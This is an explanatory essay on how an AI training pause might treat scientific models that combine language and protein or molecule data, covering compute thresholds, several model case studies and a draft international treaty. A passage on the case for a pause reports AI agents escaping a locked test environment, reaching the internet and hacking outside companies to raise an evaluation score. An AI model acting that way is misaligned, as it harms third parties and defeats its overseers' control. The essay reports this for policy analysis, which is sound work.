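# Should scientific AI models that use language be restricted or exempt by default under a training pause?

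## What would a training pause have to decide about scientific models that use language?

A laboratory might want to train a chat model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) further on protein sequences and small molecules. A chemist could then ask in plain English for an enzyme that survives heat and get back a candidate sequence. But a training pause is in force, which is a binding halt or cap on AI training runs above a set size or capability, enforced by one or more countries. The pause has a carve-out, or written exception, for training narrow scientific tools. The laboratory says its model is such a tool. The regulator replies that the model will still write code and essays, and may reason better in general after the extra training. Neither side can prove much, because the further-trained model does not exist yet.

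A narrow model is competent only at a limited set of related tasks, such as predicting protein structures. A general model is competent at a wide range of unrelated tasks, including ones its developer did not aim at. The laboratory is proposing a hybrid model, which learns from both human language and scientific data such as protein sequences, molecules or crystals. The term "hybrid" describes only the training data, so a regulator cannot tell from it whether the finished model is narrow or general. A model that learnt just enough English to read a fixed set of protein labels could be about as narrow as one with no English at all. A model that starts out as a full chat model probably could not be that narrow unless the new training erased most of what it had learnt.

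### How a pause would measure a run

Rules for the most advanced AI systems have mostly started from the size of the training run. In January 2025 Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that the laws then in preparation in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the path to more capable models. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from bulk data. Anything after it is post-training, and the laboratory's run belongs there.)

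The size of a training run is a practical criterion for a regulator because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Capability is harder to assess in advance because there is no model to test yet.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

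training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of data that is often part of a word, or a single amino acid in a protein. To make its prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, so another four.

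If the laboratory has 100 billion tokens of protein and molecule data, its run needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. If the chat model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training took 150 times as much compute, about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a pause with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the new run alone would be more than twenty times below the limit, and the laboratory would need no exemption. With the original training included, the total would be more than six times the limit. So before anyone can argue about whether a model is narrow enough to exempt, the drafters have to decide whether its compute includes the training of the model it was built from.

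The estimate is rough. It fits dense networks best; for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. It also misses some of the compute used in post-training methods where the model generates its own practice answers. Caputo's larger worry was that pretraining might be reaching its limits and that companies might be getting new capability from "reasoning" at the time of use instead, which a count of pretraining FLOP leaves out. A more basic limitation for hybrid models is that compute measures the size of a training run but doesn't show how broad the resulting model will be, because a FLOP used to train on proteins counts the same as one used to train on novels. A pause that uses compute therefore needs a separate rule for science.

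Some recent proposals drop training compute as the test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered four options for slowing American companies, and these would treat a protein run at such a company quite differently:

- The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running finished models for customers. That would stop the protein run without anyone asking whether it was science.
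- The second reserves perhaps 70 per cent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work. The protein run would have to compete for what remained, or go ahead inside the safety share if the rules let it.
- The third stops companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, perhaps until nine months after those models finish training. A model that only designs enzymes would be untouched.
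- The fourth caps the risk a company may create, as outside assessors judge it. Everything would then depend on what the assessors thought of the protein model.

The second option raises a problem similar to the narrow-or-general one, since auditors would have to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues avoid this by having auditors check only that the company publishes all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Their approach suggests that a pause might sometimes rely on checking what a developer did, which is easier than determining what kind of model it has.

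### The two defaults

The pause needs a default rule for hybrid models that nobody has shown to be either narrow or general. A restrict-first default would bar anyone from training such a model until someone shows that it is narrow, while an exempt-first default would allow training until someone shows that it is general.

In the law of evidence, the burden of proof is the duty to supply enough evidence or lose. It would normally fall on the laboratory under a restrict-first default and on the regulator under an exempt-first one. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to overturn the default. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an ordinary civil claim often needs only to be more likely true than not.

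The default changes the outcome only when evidence about a model is missing or indecisive. Suppose thorough tests show that a model can fold proteins but fails at everything else. Regulators would allow it under either default, since the developer has shown that it should be exempt and nobody has shown that it should be restricted.

The range of cases in which the default matters depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a regulator must be 90 per cent sure to depart from the default, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to a model being general. A restrict-first regulator permits the training run only if *p* is 10 per cent or less, because the model must be at least 90 per cent likely to be narrow. An exempt-first regulator blocks the run only if *p* is 90 per cent or more. Between those values, the outcome depends entirely on the default. If the standard is 51 per cent instead, the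 default matters only when *p* is between 49 and 51 per cent. Someone who argues for a default without naming a standard of proof therefore leaves out most of what would determine its effect.

Inside the band, the restrict-first rule blocks some models that are actually narrow (a wrongful restriction), and the exempt-first rule permits some that are actually general (a wrongful exemption). The laboratory's run probably falls inside the band at any demanding standard, because its chat model is general now, the new data are narrow, and the regulator has to decide before seeing the result.

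### Would anyone actually impose a pause?

No government appears to have enacted a binding pause on AI training as of early December 2026. Six months ago the idea was marginal, but it now comes up in statements by the heads of the largest AI companies.

An accident was a major reason for that. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said it "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

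*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, came out a week later. An early count put the number of signatories at 1,171, and Willison (2026) gave it as 1,324 at the start of August. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They are not asking for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the tools are for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The statement does not mention exemptions for science or anything else.

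A far more detailed scheme, *AI 2040*, had appeared on 9 July. It is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, and its recommended course is called Plan A. In Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, AI companies make their research public, and the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) said when they announced the scenario that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They present Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. It is more a slowdown than a stop, because the companies keep scaling up, slowly and in view of one another.

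Anthropic's chief executive proposed something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the OpenAI breach showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do with more ability. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then an attempt at global coordination.

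On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He also asked for legislation, including a power to block the training of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. For a developer whose model is over the threshold, that power would feel much like a pause. The laboratory's question would arise again for a hybrid model near the threshold, whether or not the law was called a pause.

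Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both delays were voluntary, so neither is a binding training pause. A delay that covers only pretraining also would not affect a post-training run on proteins.

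President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that America must stay ahead of China, and Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*).

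In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. His median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research carries on, though this was probably a slight underestimate. It isn't obvious whether teaching a chat model about proteins counts as AI research and development, since the purpose is biological but the method is AI development. A pause on "AI R&D" would need a rule for such work, as would a pause on large runs.

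The disagreement comes from different views of how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than America's lead over China allows and would therefore require a treaty. The difference matters to the laboratory because a mistaken refusal that would be a nuisance for six weeks could end the project if it lasted ten years.

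## Why are these models hard to call narrow or general?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is easy to call narrow. A user enters a protein, perhaps with a drug molecule that might bind to it, and gets back a predicted three-dimensional structure. *Technical Report I* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such structure predictors have one type of input and one type of output, and that none takes instructions in plain language or explains its answers. Nobody could ask AlphaFold 3 to write computer code, because it has no way to receive the request or return the result. A regulator could tell this from the design, before the model is trained.

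A language part removes that assurance. Three recent designs add one in different ways, but each builds on an existing general model. The finished models are hard to classify mostly because of that choice.

### Treating molecules as text

Chemists write molecules as strings of characters. In the common SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO. Biologists write a protein as one letter per amino acid and DNA as one letter per base. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a sequence, and the same procedure works on these strings. So a developer can train one network on a single stream of sentences, proteins, molecules and descriptions of crystals, with tags marking where a protein or molecule begins and ends. The model can then take a question in English followed by a protein sequence, and reply in English or with another sequence.

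In *SciReasoner*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built two models this way, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They started from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of general language models, which anyone can download. They then pretrained the models further on 206 billion tokens, including 55 billion of protein data, 50 billion of chemistry, 30 billion of DNA, 26 billion of RNA and 5 billion of materials science. The remaining 40 billion are probably ordinary web text, which they included to preserve the models' language skills. Next, they trained the models on about 40 million worked examples from roughly 100 tasks, with general text making up 27 per cent. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic score strengthens whatever led to its better answers.

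At six operations per parameter per token, the further pretraining of the larger model took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.06 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model also went through the worked examples five times, which added about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP if they averaged 500 tokens each. The total would still be nearly seventy times below a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it excludes the original training of Qwen3, which almost certainly took far more compute.

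SciReasoner had the best result on 54 of 103 scientific tasks and came first or second on 101. Given a molecule's SMILES string, its larger version produced the correct systematic name 57 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the best specialist language model and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model of the time. A specialist model with no language component still did better at predicting the reagents for a reaction (26 per cent against 22).

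In July 2026, much the same team presented a second SciReasoner in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and tried to fix a weakness of strings, which leave out most of an object's three-dimensional shape. They used separate programs to convert each protein fold, molecular shape or crystal lattice into a sequence of new tokens. At first they kept the parameters in the language model's core fixed and trained only the layers that read and write tokens, which stopped the unfamiliar tokens from damaging what the model had already learned. Then they trained all the parameters together. Their data again included general web text, mathematics and exercises in following instructions.

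Tang and colleagues found published specialist models for 33 tasks, and their own model matched or beat them on 26. In retrosynthesis (working out what ingredients would make a given molecule), it was right 72 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the specialist they chose. Its lead would have been smaller against a specialist that Wang and colleagues had listed at 70 per cent on the same benchmark the year before. The new model was weaker than a specialist at predicting whether two human proteins interact (73 per cent against 77).

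A 14-billion-parameter model would have to process about 12 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly sixty times as many tokens as the 2025 models used for their further pretraining, so the 2026 run was probably also well below that threshold.

A regulator would learn little about general ability from these results. All 86 benchmarks that Tang and colleagues report belong to chemistry, materials science or biology. The model did about as well as general models on the few that consist of written questions. For example, it scored 88 per cent on multiple-choice chemistry questions, compared with 91 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model clearly still understands English, but none of the 86 tests measures whether it can write software or plan a long task.

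### Adding science to a very large general model

Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers also led the SciReasoner work, released a much larger model in March 2026. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a "Specializable Generalist", meant to be good at science and at everything else.

Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, most of them in separate sub-networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so only 22 billion parameters are active at a time. Zou and colleagues made the model by copying the experts of an earlier one, Intern-S1, until there were four times as many. The copies then became different from one another during further training on 6 trillion tokens of text and captioned images. The team also produced about 270 billion tokens of new captions for scientific images from PDFs in the life sciences, chemistry, earth sciences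 and materials science.

Scientific data and ordinary prose can interfere with each other in training. To limit this, Zou and colleagues rewrote database entries as sentences and varied the wording of repetitive questions. They also put one fixed prefix before scientific examples and another before general ones, so that the model could learn to handle each kind differently. A model trained this way could look narrower under the scientific prefix than it is, which might mislead an inspector.

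Training on the 6 trillion tokens took about 6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, counting only active parameters. This is just under 10²⁴ and excludes the reinforcement learning and the training that went into Intern-S1. Under a badly drafted rule that counted all trillion parameters, the same run would come to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times as much.

Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialist biology language model trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of 21 tasks, averaging 52.5 against the specialist's 39.2. They take this as a sign that general ability helps with specialised work. It could be, but Intern-S1-Pro is also much larger, and they had rewritten its data into more fluent text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. More than a quarter of the gap in the averages also comes from one task, predicting how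 brightly a protein fluoresces, on which the specialist scored 2.6 and Intern-S1-Pro 78.1. Tang and colleagues list a different specialist at 0.70 out of 1 on a fluorescence task, which suggests that the biology model was a weak baseline there.

The general results are easier to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Intern-S1-Pro scored 86.6 per cent, between GPT-5.2 (85.9) and Gemini 3 Pro (89.3). It scored well below GPT-5.2 at programming (74.3 against 87.7) but higher on a test of simulated customer support for services such as telecoms (80.9 against 76.6), a skill protein chemists don't need. If Shanghai AI Laboratory applied for a science exemption for its next model, the regulator would be assessing a good scientific tool that was also close to the best general models of its day.

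### Attaching a structure predictor to a chat model

Calpha, which Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, keeps more of the specialist machinery. It predicts the structure of a single protein chain in four steps:

1. The user types a request and the protein's sequence into an ordinary chat.
2. ESM2, a separate network that learnt from protein sequences, adds information about each amino acid to the input.
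3. Qwen3.5-9B, a general chat model with about 9 billion parameters, processes the whole message. It answers an ordinary question in words. If the user wants a structure, it produces a special token instead.
4. That token starts SimpleFold, a structure predictor. SimpleFold takes the chat model's internal values for each amino acid and turns them into coordinates for the atoms.

SimpleFold gets all its information about the protein through the chat model. In tests, four of the five kinds of request always started SimpleFold, and the fifth started it at least 95 per cent of the time. It started by mistake on at most 1.4 per cent of the questions that called for an answer in words.

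Liu and colleagues first trained all of Qwen together with a small version of SimpleFold, using 2 billion tokens, of which 75 per cent were protein tasks and 25 per cent general text and reasoning. Then they attached the full-sized SimpleFold, froze both models, and trained only a connector of 8.4 million parameters between them. The first stage took about 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The second took 11 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which is at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at their full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The two stages together used less than 1/2,000 of 10²⁴ FLOP.

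Liu and colleagues scored the structures with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). On protein domains from CASP16, a round of the field's main prediction contest, Calpha scored 0.635, SimpleFold on its own scored 0.704, and ESMFold, an older specialist, scored 0.762. On an easier set of recent structures, Calpha came close to ESMFold (0.900 against 0.905). Liu and colleagues also asked four general chat models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to write out coordinates without tools. Their average scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, barely better than those for a random chain.

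Much of Calpha's performance comes from the specialist models inside it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the small pretrained SimpleFold with one that started from random parameters, the score at the same point in training was 0.270 instead of 0.672. Sending the information through a chat model has not made predictions more accurate than giving ESM2's output directly to SimpleFold, and Calpha did worse on longer proteins. So far, the language part only gives users a convenient way to request predictions. The team hopes that reasoning in words will eventually improve the structures, but hasn't tested that.

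Qwen did lose some general ability in the training. Its score on 350 MMLU-Pro questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent, or about 25 fewer correct answers. When the team cut the share of general data from 25 to 15 per cent, the score fell another five points and the folding did not improve. If that holds more widely, a developer has no scientific reason to remove general skills and would do so only to satisfy a regulator.

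A developer could also leave both models unchanged and have a chat model run a protein-folding program as an outside tool. This would not require training a hybrid model, so a training pause would not prevent it.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

Scientists who build these models use the word "general" in their own way. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) divides them into general-purpose models and models specific to a field such as chemistry, astronomy or the life sciences. SciReasoner would probably count as general under that division because it covers several sciences, but a regulator enforcing a pause would want to know whether it can also do things outside science. An agreement that borrowed its terms from the scientific literature could therefore classify a model as general when it can only do science, or as domain-specific when it can also do things outside science.

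Even outside that literature, people can mean four different things by calling a model narrow.

People who call a model narrow may mean that its purpose is narrow. A laboratory that only wants better enzymes has a narrow purpose, even if it starts with a chat model that can write essays. Calpha, by contrast, has a broad purpose, since Liu and colleagues say they are working towards a "general-purpose LLM" that can also fold proteins. Purpose gives some indication of how a developer will use and sell a model, but it doesn't limit what the model can do for anyone else who obtains it.

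They may mean that the training data are narrow. As with compute, whether that is true depends on whether inherited training counts. The new data in the enzyme laboratory's proposed run are entirely scientific, but they would make up less than 1 per cent of everything the finished model had learnt from. A developer would point to the new data and a wary regulator to the total, and both would be right.

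People who call a model narrow may mean that its measured ability is narrow. Intern-S1-Pro is general by this standard. So is Calpha, which answers 70 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions when guessing would get about 10. But Calpha is a worse general model than Qwen3.5-9B, the model it came from, so whether a pause should cover it depends on what the pause is for. If the aim is to stop people training general models at all, Calpha should not go ahead. Calpha seems harmless if the aim is to stop general models from getting better, because anyone who wanted a general model could download Qwen3.5-9B instead. Intern-S1-Pro would fail under either aim, since it scored 3.1 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 86.0 to 93.1.

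An exemption for "narrow" models therefore depends on a slightly different property from the one that worries many supporters of a pause. A regulator could instead base the rule on whether a training run would make the starting model better at general tasks. That would be more lenient toward projects like Calpha, though the regulator would still have to predict the run's effect beforehand.

Finally, they may mean that the model would stay narrow even after a little more training. This is the hardest kind of narrowness to establish. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that a little training can bring out abilities a model does not show. After its scientific pretraining, their model only continued the text it was given and did not follow instructions or reason step by step. They restored both behaviours with a fairly small set of examples, and say that this needed only "a lightweight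 intervention" because Qwen3 had already learnt the format. They did not try the same procedure on a model without that history, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Calpha shows that a chat model can be given a skill it lacks on a small budget, at least when ready-made specialist parts are available. Neither case shows how cheaply someone could restore general skills that a model had lost through scientific training.

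AlphaFold 3 poses much less risk of this kind because it has no dormant English skill to recover, and anyone who wanted one would do better to start from a language model. For the hybrids, the importance of hidden ability depends on what is already public. A misuser gains little by recovering general skills from a scientific model if anyone can download the model it was built from. But if the starting model is secret and more capable than anything public, releasing a "narrow" model built from it could also release much of its ability.

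The models compare as follows. The last column is a judgement from how the developers built them, since nobody has measured it directly.

| Model | Purpose | New training data | Measured ability | With cheap further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Probably still narrow |
| SciReasoner | Several sciences | Mainly scientific, some general | Broad within science, unclear outside it | Probably general |
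| Intern-S1-Pro | Science and general use | Mixed | General | General |
| Calpha | General use, with folding | 75 per cent protein tasks | General, but weaker than its starting model | General |

### What a regulator could see, and when

A regulator deciding on a hybrid model before training could still find out a good deal:

- The starting model already exists, so inspectors can test it. They can also ask how much compute went into it.
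- The developer can declare the amount and mix of new data, which gives the approximate compute of the new run.
- The plan shows which parameters will change. In the second stage of Calpha's training, Qwen was frozen, so its general ability could not rise or fall. An inspector could confirm this afterwards by checking that its parameters were identical.
- The design shows what can go in and come out. A model that can output only atomic coordinates is a very different proposition from one that can also output text.
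- The developer can state the purpose and any later stages of training, though the regulator would have to take some of that on trust.

The starting model's test scores may be the most useful item on the list. Calpha's MMLU-Pro score was 7 points below its starting model's, and Intern-S1-Pro's was 3 points above its predecessor's. In both cases, a regulator who assumed the finished model would be about as general as the old one would have been roughly right. But these are only two cases, and both teams deliberately mixed in general data. A developer who left it out might produce a much narrower model.

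Other effects show up only after training. Wang and colleagues found that training on all the sciences together made their model much worse at some tasks, and they had to rebalance the data. Zou and colleagues caught a similar problem early, in a trial on a smaller model, where one of two ways of copying experts lowered performance by more than 20 points. A regulator could ask for a small trial like this before a large run, but the result might not carry over to a model thirty times the size.

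"After training" can also refer to several different points, because these models are trained in stages and their abilities change between them. Tang and colleagues' model got 41 per cent of retrosynthesis problems right on the first try at an early point in its post-training, and 72 per cent at the end. The reinforcement learning between those points used only about 2,000 practice problems per task. If a regulator had tested the model at the earlier point, the result would have been accurate then but out of date by the end of post-training.

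## What do the drafted pause agreements presume?

The fullest draft agreement for a training pause comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles in treaty language, most with a commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

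The draft has no category for hybrid models. Three of its articles would apply to such models, but with different presumptions. Large training runs need permission whatever their purpose, while research on scientific applications is allowed unless it advances general AI.

### Limits on the size of a run

Under Article IV, the treatment of a training run depends on its compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
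- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments must prevent the run.
- For post-training, the ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

In this agreement, post-training includes any training of a model that already existed when the agreement came into force. By the middle of 2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues thought that governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large changes to them. If a laboratory builds on an older chat model, the original training doesn't count, but the ceiling on the new training is a tenth as high.

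None of the limits depends on what a model learns. A "training run" is any process that adjusts an AI's parameters by gradient methods or other search, whatever the data. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They don't mention protein or materials models in that passage.

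The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they chose compute as "an available proxy". They set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below what developers used to train strong models in 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴), to leave a margin for better algorithms. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴. The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop most of this progress, but if they failed, the agreement's technical body could lower the limits. A hybrid model whose training compute was under the ceiling in the first year of a pause might then be over it in the third.

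### Approval without a test of narrowness

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the technical body would receive the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the training site, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it started. Either side could refuse or ask for changes, and the laboratory could not begin if one side did nothing.

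That procedure restricts first, but it applies to every model of this size, and a model doesn't have to be narrow to be approved. Article IV requires inspectors to check only that the code uses techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues expect models below 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, so inspectors could approve an ordinary chat model in this range. The developer of a hybrid model might therefore get permission without persuading anyone that the model is narrow, or be refused despite excellent evidence. The article names only one ground for refusal, which is failing to give the technical body's staff enough access to the data, but inspectors may refuse for other reasons, and it sets no standard of proof.

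The list of techniques could cause more trouble for science than the question of whether a model is narrow or general. Scher and colleagues count architectures, data preparation and ways of splitting data into tokens among the methods of AI development. Tang and colleagues invented new tokens for protein folds and crystal lattices. If their run had exceeded 10²² FLOP under this agreement, the technical body might have had to approve the tokens first, even if nobody thought the model was dangerous.

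Supervision would continue once training began. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if it found worrying abilities. This partly solves the problem that a regulator has to decide whether to allow training before there is a model to test, since it could withdraw permission if better evidence called for it.

### What the draft assumes about unauthorised runs

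Article II contains the draft's most explicit presumption. If someone exceeds Article IV's limits without authorisation, the other countries are to assume that the aim was to create superintelligence, which the article defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

This presumption concerns the developer's aim, not whether large scientific models are dangerous, and it arises only after a breach. A laboratory that stays below the limits or obtains permission never has to rebut it.

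A laboratory that broke the limits could face severe consequences. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, countries could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Because of the presumption in Article II, countries probably would not have to prove what an unauthorised run was for. The run would still be a breach even if evidence showed that the model could only fold proteins, though the accused country could raise that evidence in the agreement's dispute procedure.

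This is harsh on an honest biologist who miscounts. The reason is that a country caught training a secret general model would have a strong incentive to call it medical research, and its rivals might not be able to check in time. The presumption moves that argument to an earlier stage, when the developer can still ask for permission and inspectors can still look at the data.

### Exceptions for training and freedom for research

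The technical body may grant carve-outs from the training limits. Article IV mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. The United States and China could each veto any carve-out.

A presumption of approval is the closest the draft comes to exempting any training by default. Someone would first have to obtain the carve-out, and Scher and colleagues don't specify what evidence that would take. After that, similar projects would presumably start with the presumption in their favour.

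The carve-outs exempt activities, so they depend mostly on purpose. A chat model trained on drug molecules may serve a medical purpose even if it also writes software. MIRI describes these exceptions as covering specialised runs with "narrow safety or medical purposes", which suggests it doesn't want to exempt such a model. But the word "narrow" is not in the article itself, and the decision would depend on what the director-general considered safe.

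Scientific discovery is not among the named activities either, so a developer working on battery materials or industrial enzymes would have to rely on the phrase about other safe activities.

Article VIII, on research, is much more permissive. It restricts only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation is unrestricted as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] levels". Under the next paragraph, application research such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This second condition does not mention superintelligence.

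The two wordings could give different results for a hybrid. Intern-S1-Pro did better than its predecessor on general tests but was not ahead of the best models of its day. Its developers had arguably advanced general capabilities under the second paragraph's wording, but they could reply that they had brought nobody closer to superintelligence, which is the first paragraph's wording. Calpha, which lost some of its starting model's general ability, would pass under either wording.

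Researchers unsure whether a project was allowed could ask the agreement's research-controls division for a ruling. Article IX also suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research", a description that fits hybrid models well. A doubtful research project could therefore continue with auditors present, while a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to wait for approval.

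The natural reading is that a hybrid must satisfy both Article IV, which limits training, and Article VIII, which covers research. The training run must be small enough or have permission, and the research must not advance general ability. A laboratory might argue that it is exempt from the training limits because, according to Article VIII, the agreement "restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. That argument would be weak, since Article VIII deals with algorithms and hardware, and the carve-outs in Article IV would have little point if every scientific project were already exempt.

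### The same model, trained twice

Suppose that the laboratory's 70-billion-parameter chat model is openly available and older than the agreement. The laboratory first trains it on 120 billion tokens of molecular data:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

This training run is above the level that requires approval but below the level at which post-training is banned. The laboratory's government reports the run, both sets of inspectors sign off on it, and the training goes ahead.

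The model proves useful, so the laboratory wants to start again from the same chat model and train it on 480 billion tokens. That would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the limit for post-training. The starting model, the kind of data and the purpose have not changed, but the laboratory now needs a carve-out. The larger run would not necessarily produce a more general model. If all the extra data were molecular, the model might forget more of its English and end up narrower.

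It isn't clear what kind of exemption the laboratory should ask for. Article IV provides for supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and for a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴. A post-training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP falls within the second range, yet the separate limit on post-training bans it. Scher and colleagues presumably meant the technical body to have power over this limit too, since it can make exceptions to the higher one. A final treaty would need to make this explicit, because many of the larger hybrid projects would face the same conflict.

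If the laboratory trained a new model from scratch with the same 2 × 10²³ FLOP, it would need only the inspectors' approval, even if half the data were English. The lower limit thus most affects hybrids that start from an existing general model, as SciReasoner, Intern-S1-Pro and Calpha all did. This is partly reasonable, since the existing model brings general ability that the new run didn't have to produce. But the limit would apply equally if the existing model had been trained only on proteins.

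It also favours small models. At 10²³ FLOP, the laboratory could train its 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, or an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion. Article II has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so the laboratory might try to divide its 480 billion tokens among three runs. Each run would still need approval, so inspectors would have three chances to notice the split.

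The table below applies the draft to some real models, as if their developers repeated the training after the agreement came into force. The figures for the hybrids are the earlier estimates based on parameters, tokens and chip time.

| Training | Approximate FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Calpha, both stages | At most 4 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| SciReasoner (8 billion parameters), further pretraining only | 9.9 × 10²¹ | Free, by 1 per cent |
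| SciReasoner, with its worked examples in the same run | 1.5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Intern-S1-Pro, starting from Intern-S1 | 7.9 × 10²³ | Needs a carve-out |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out |

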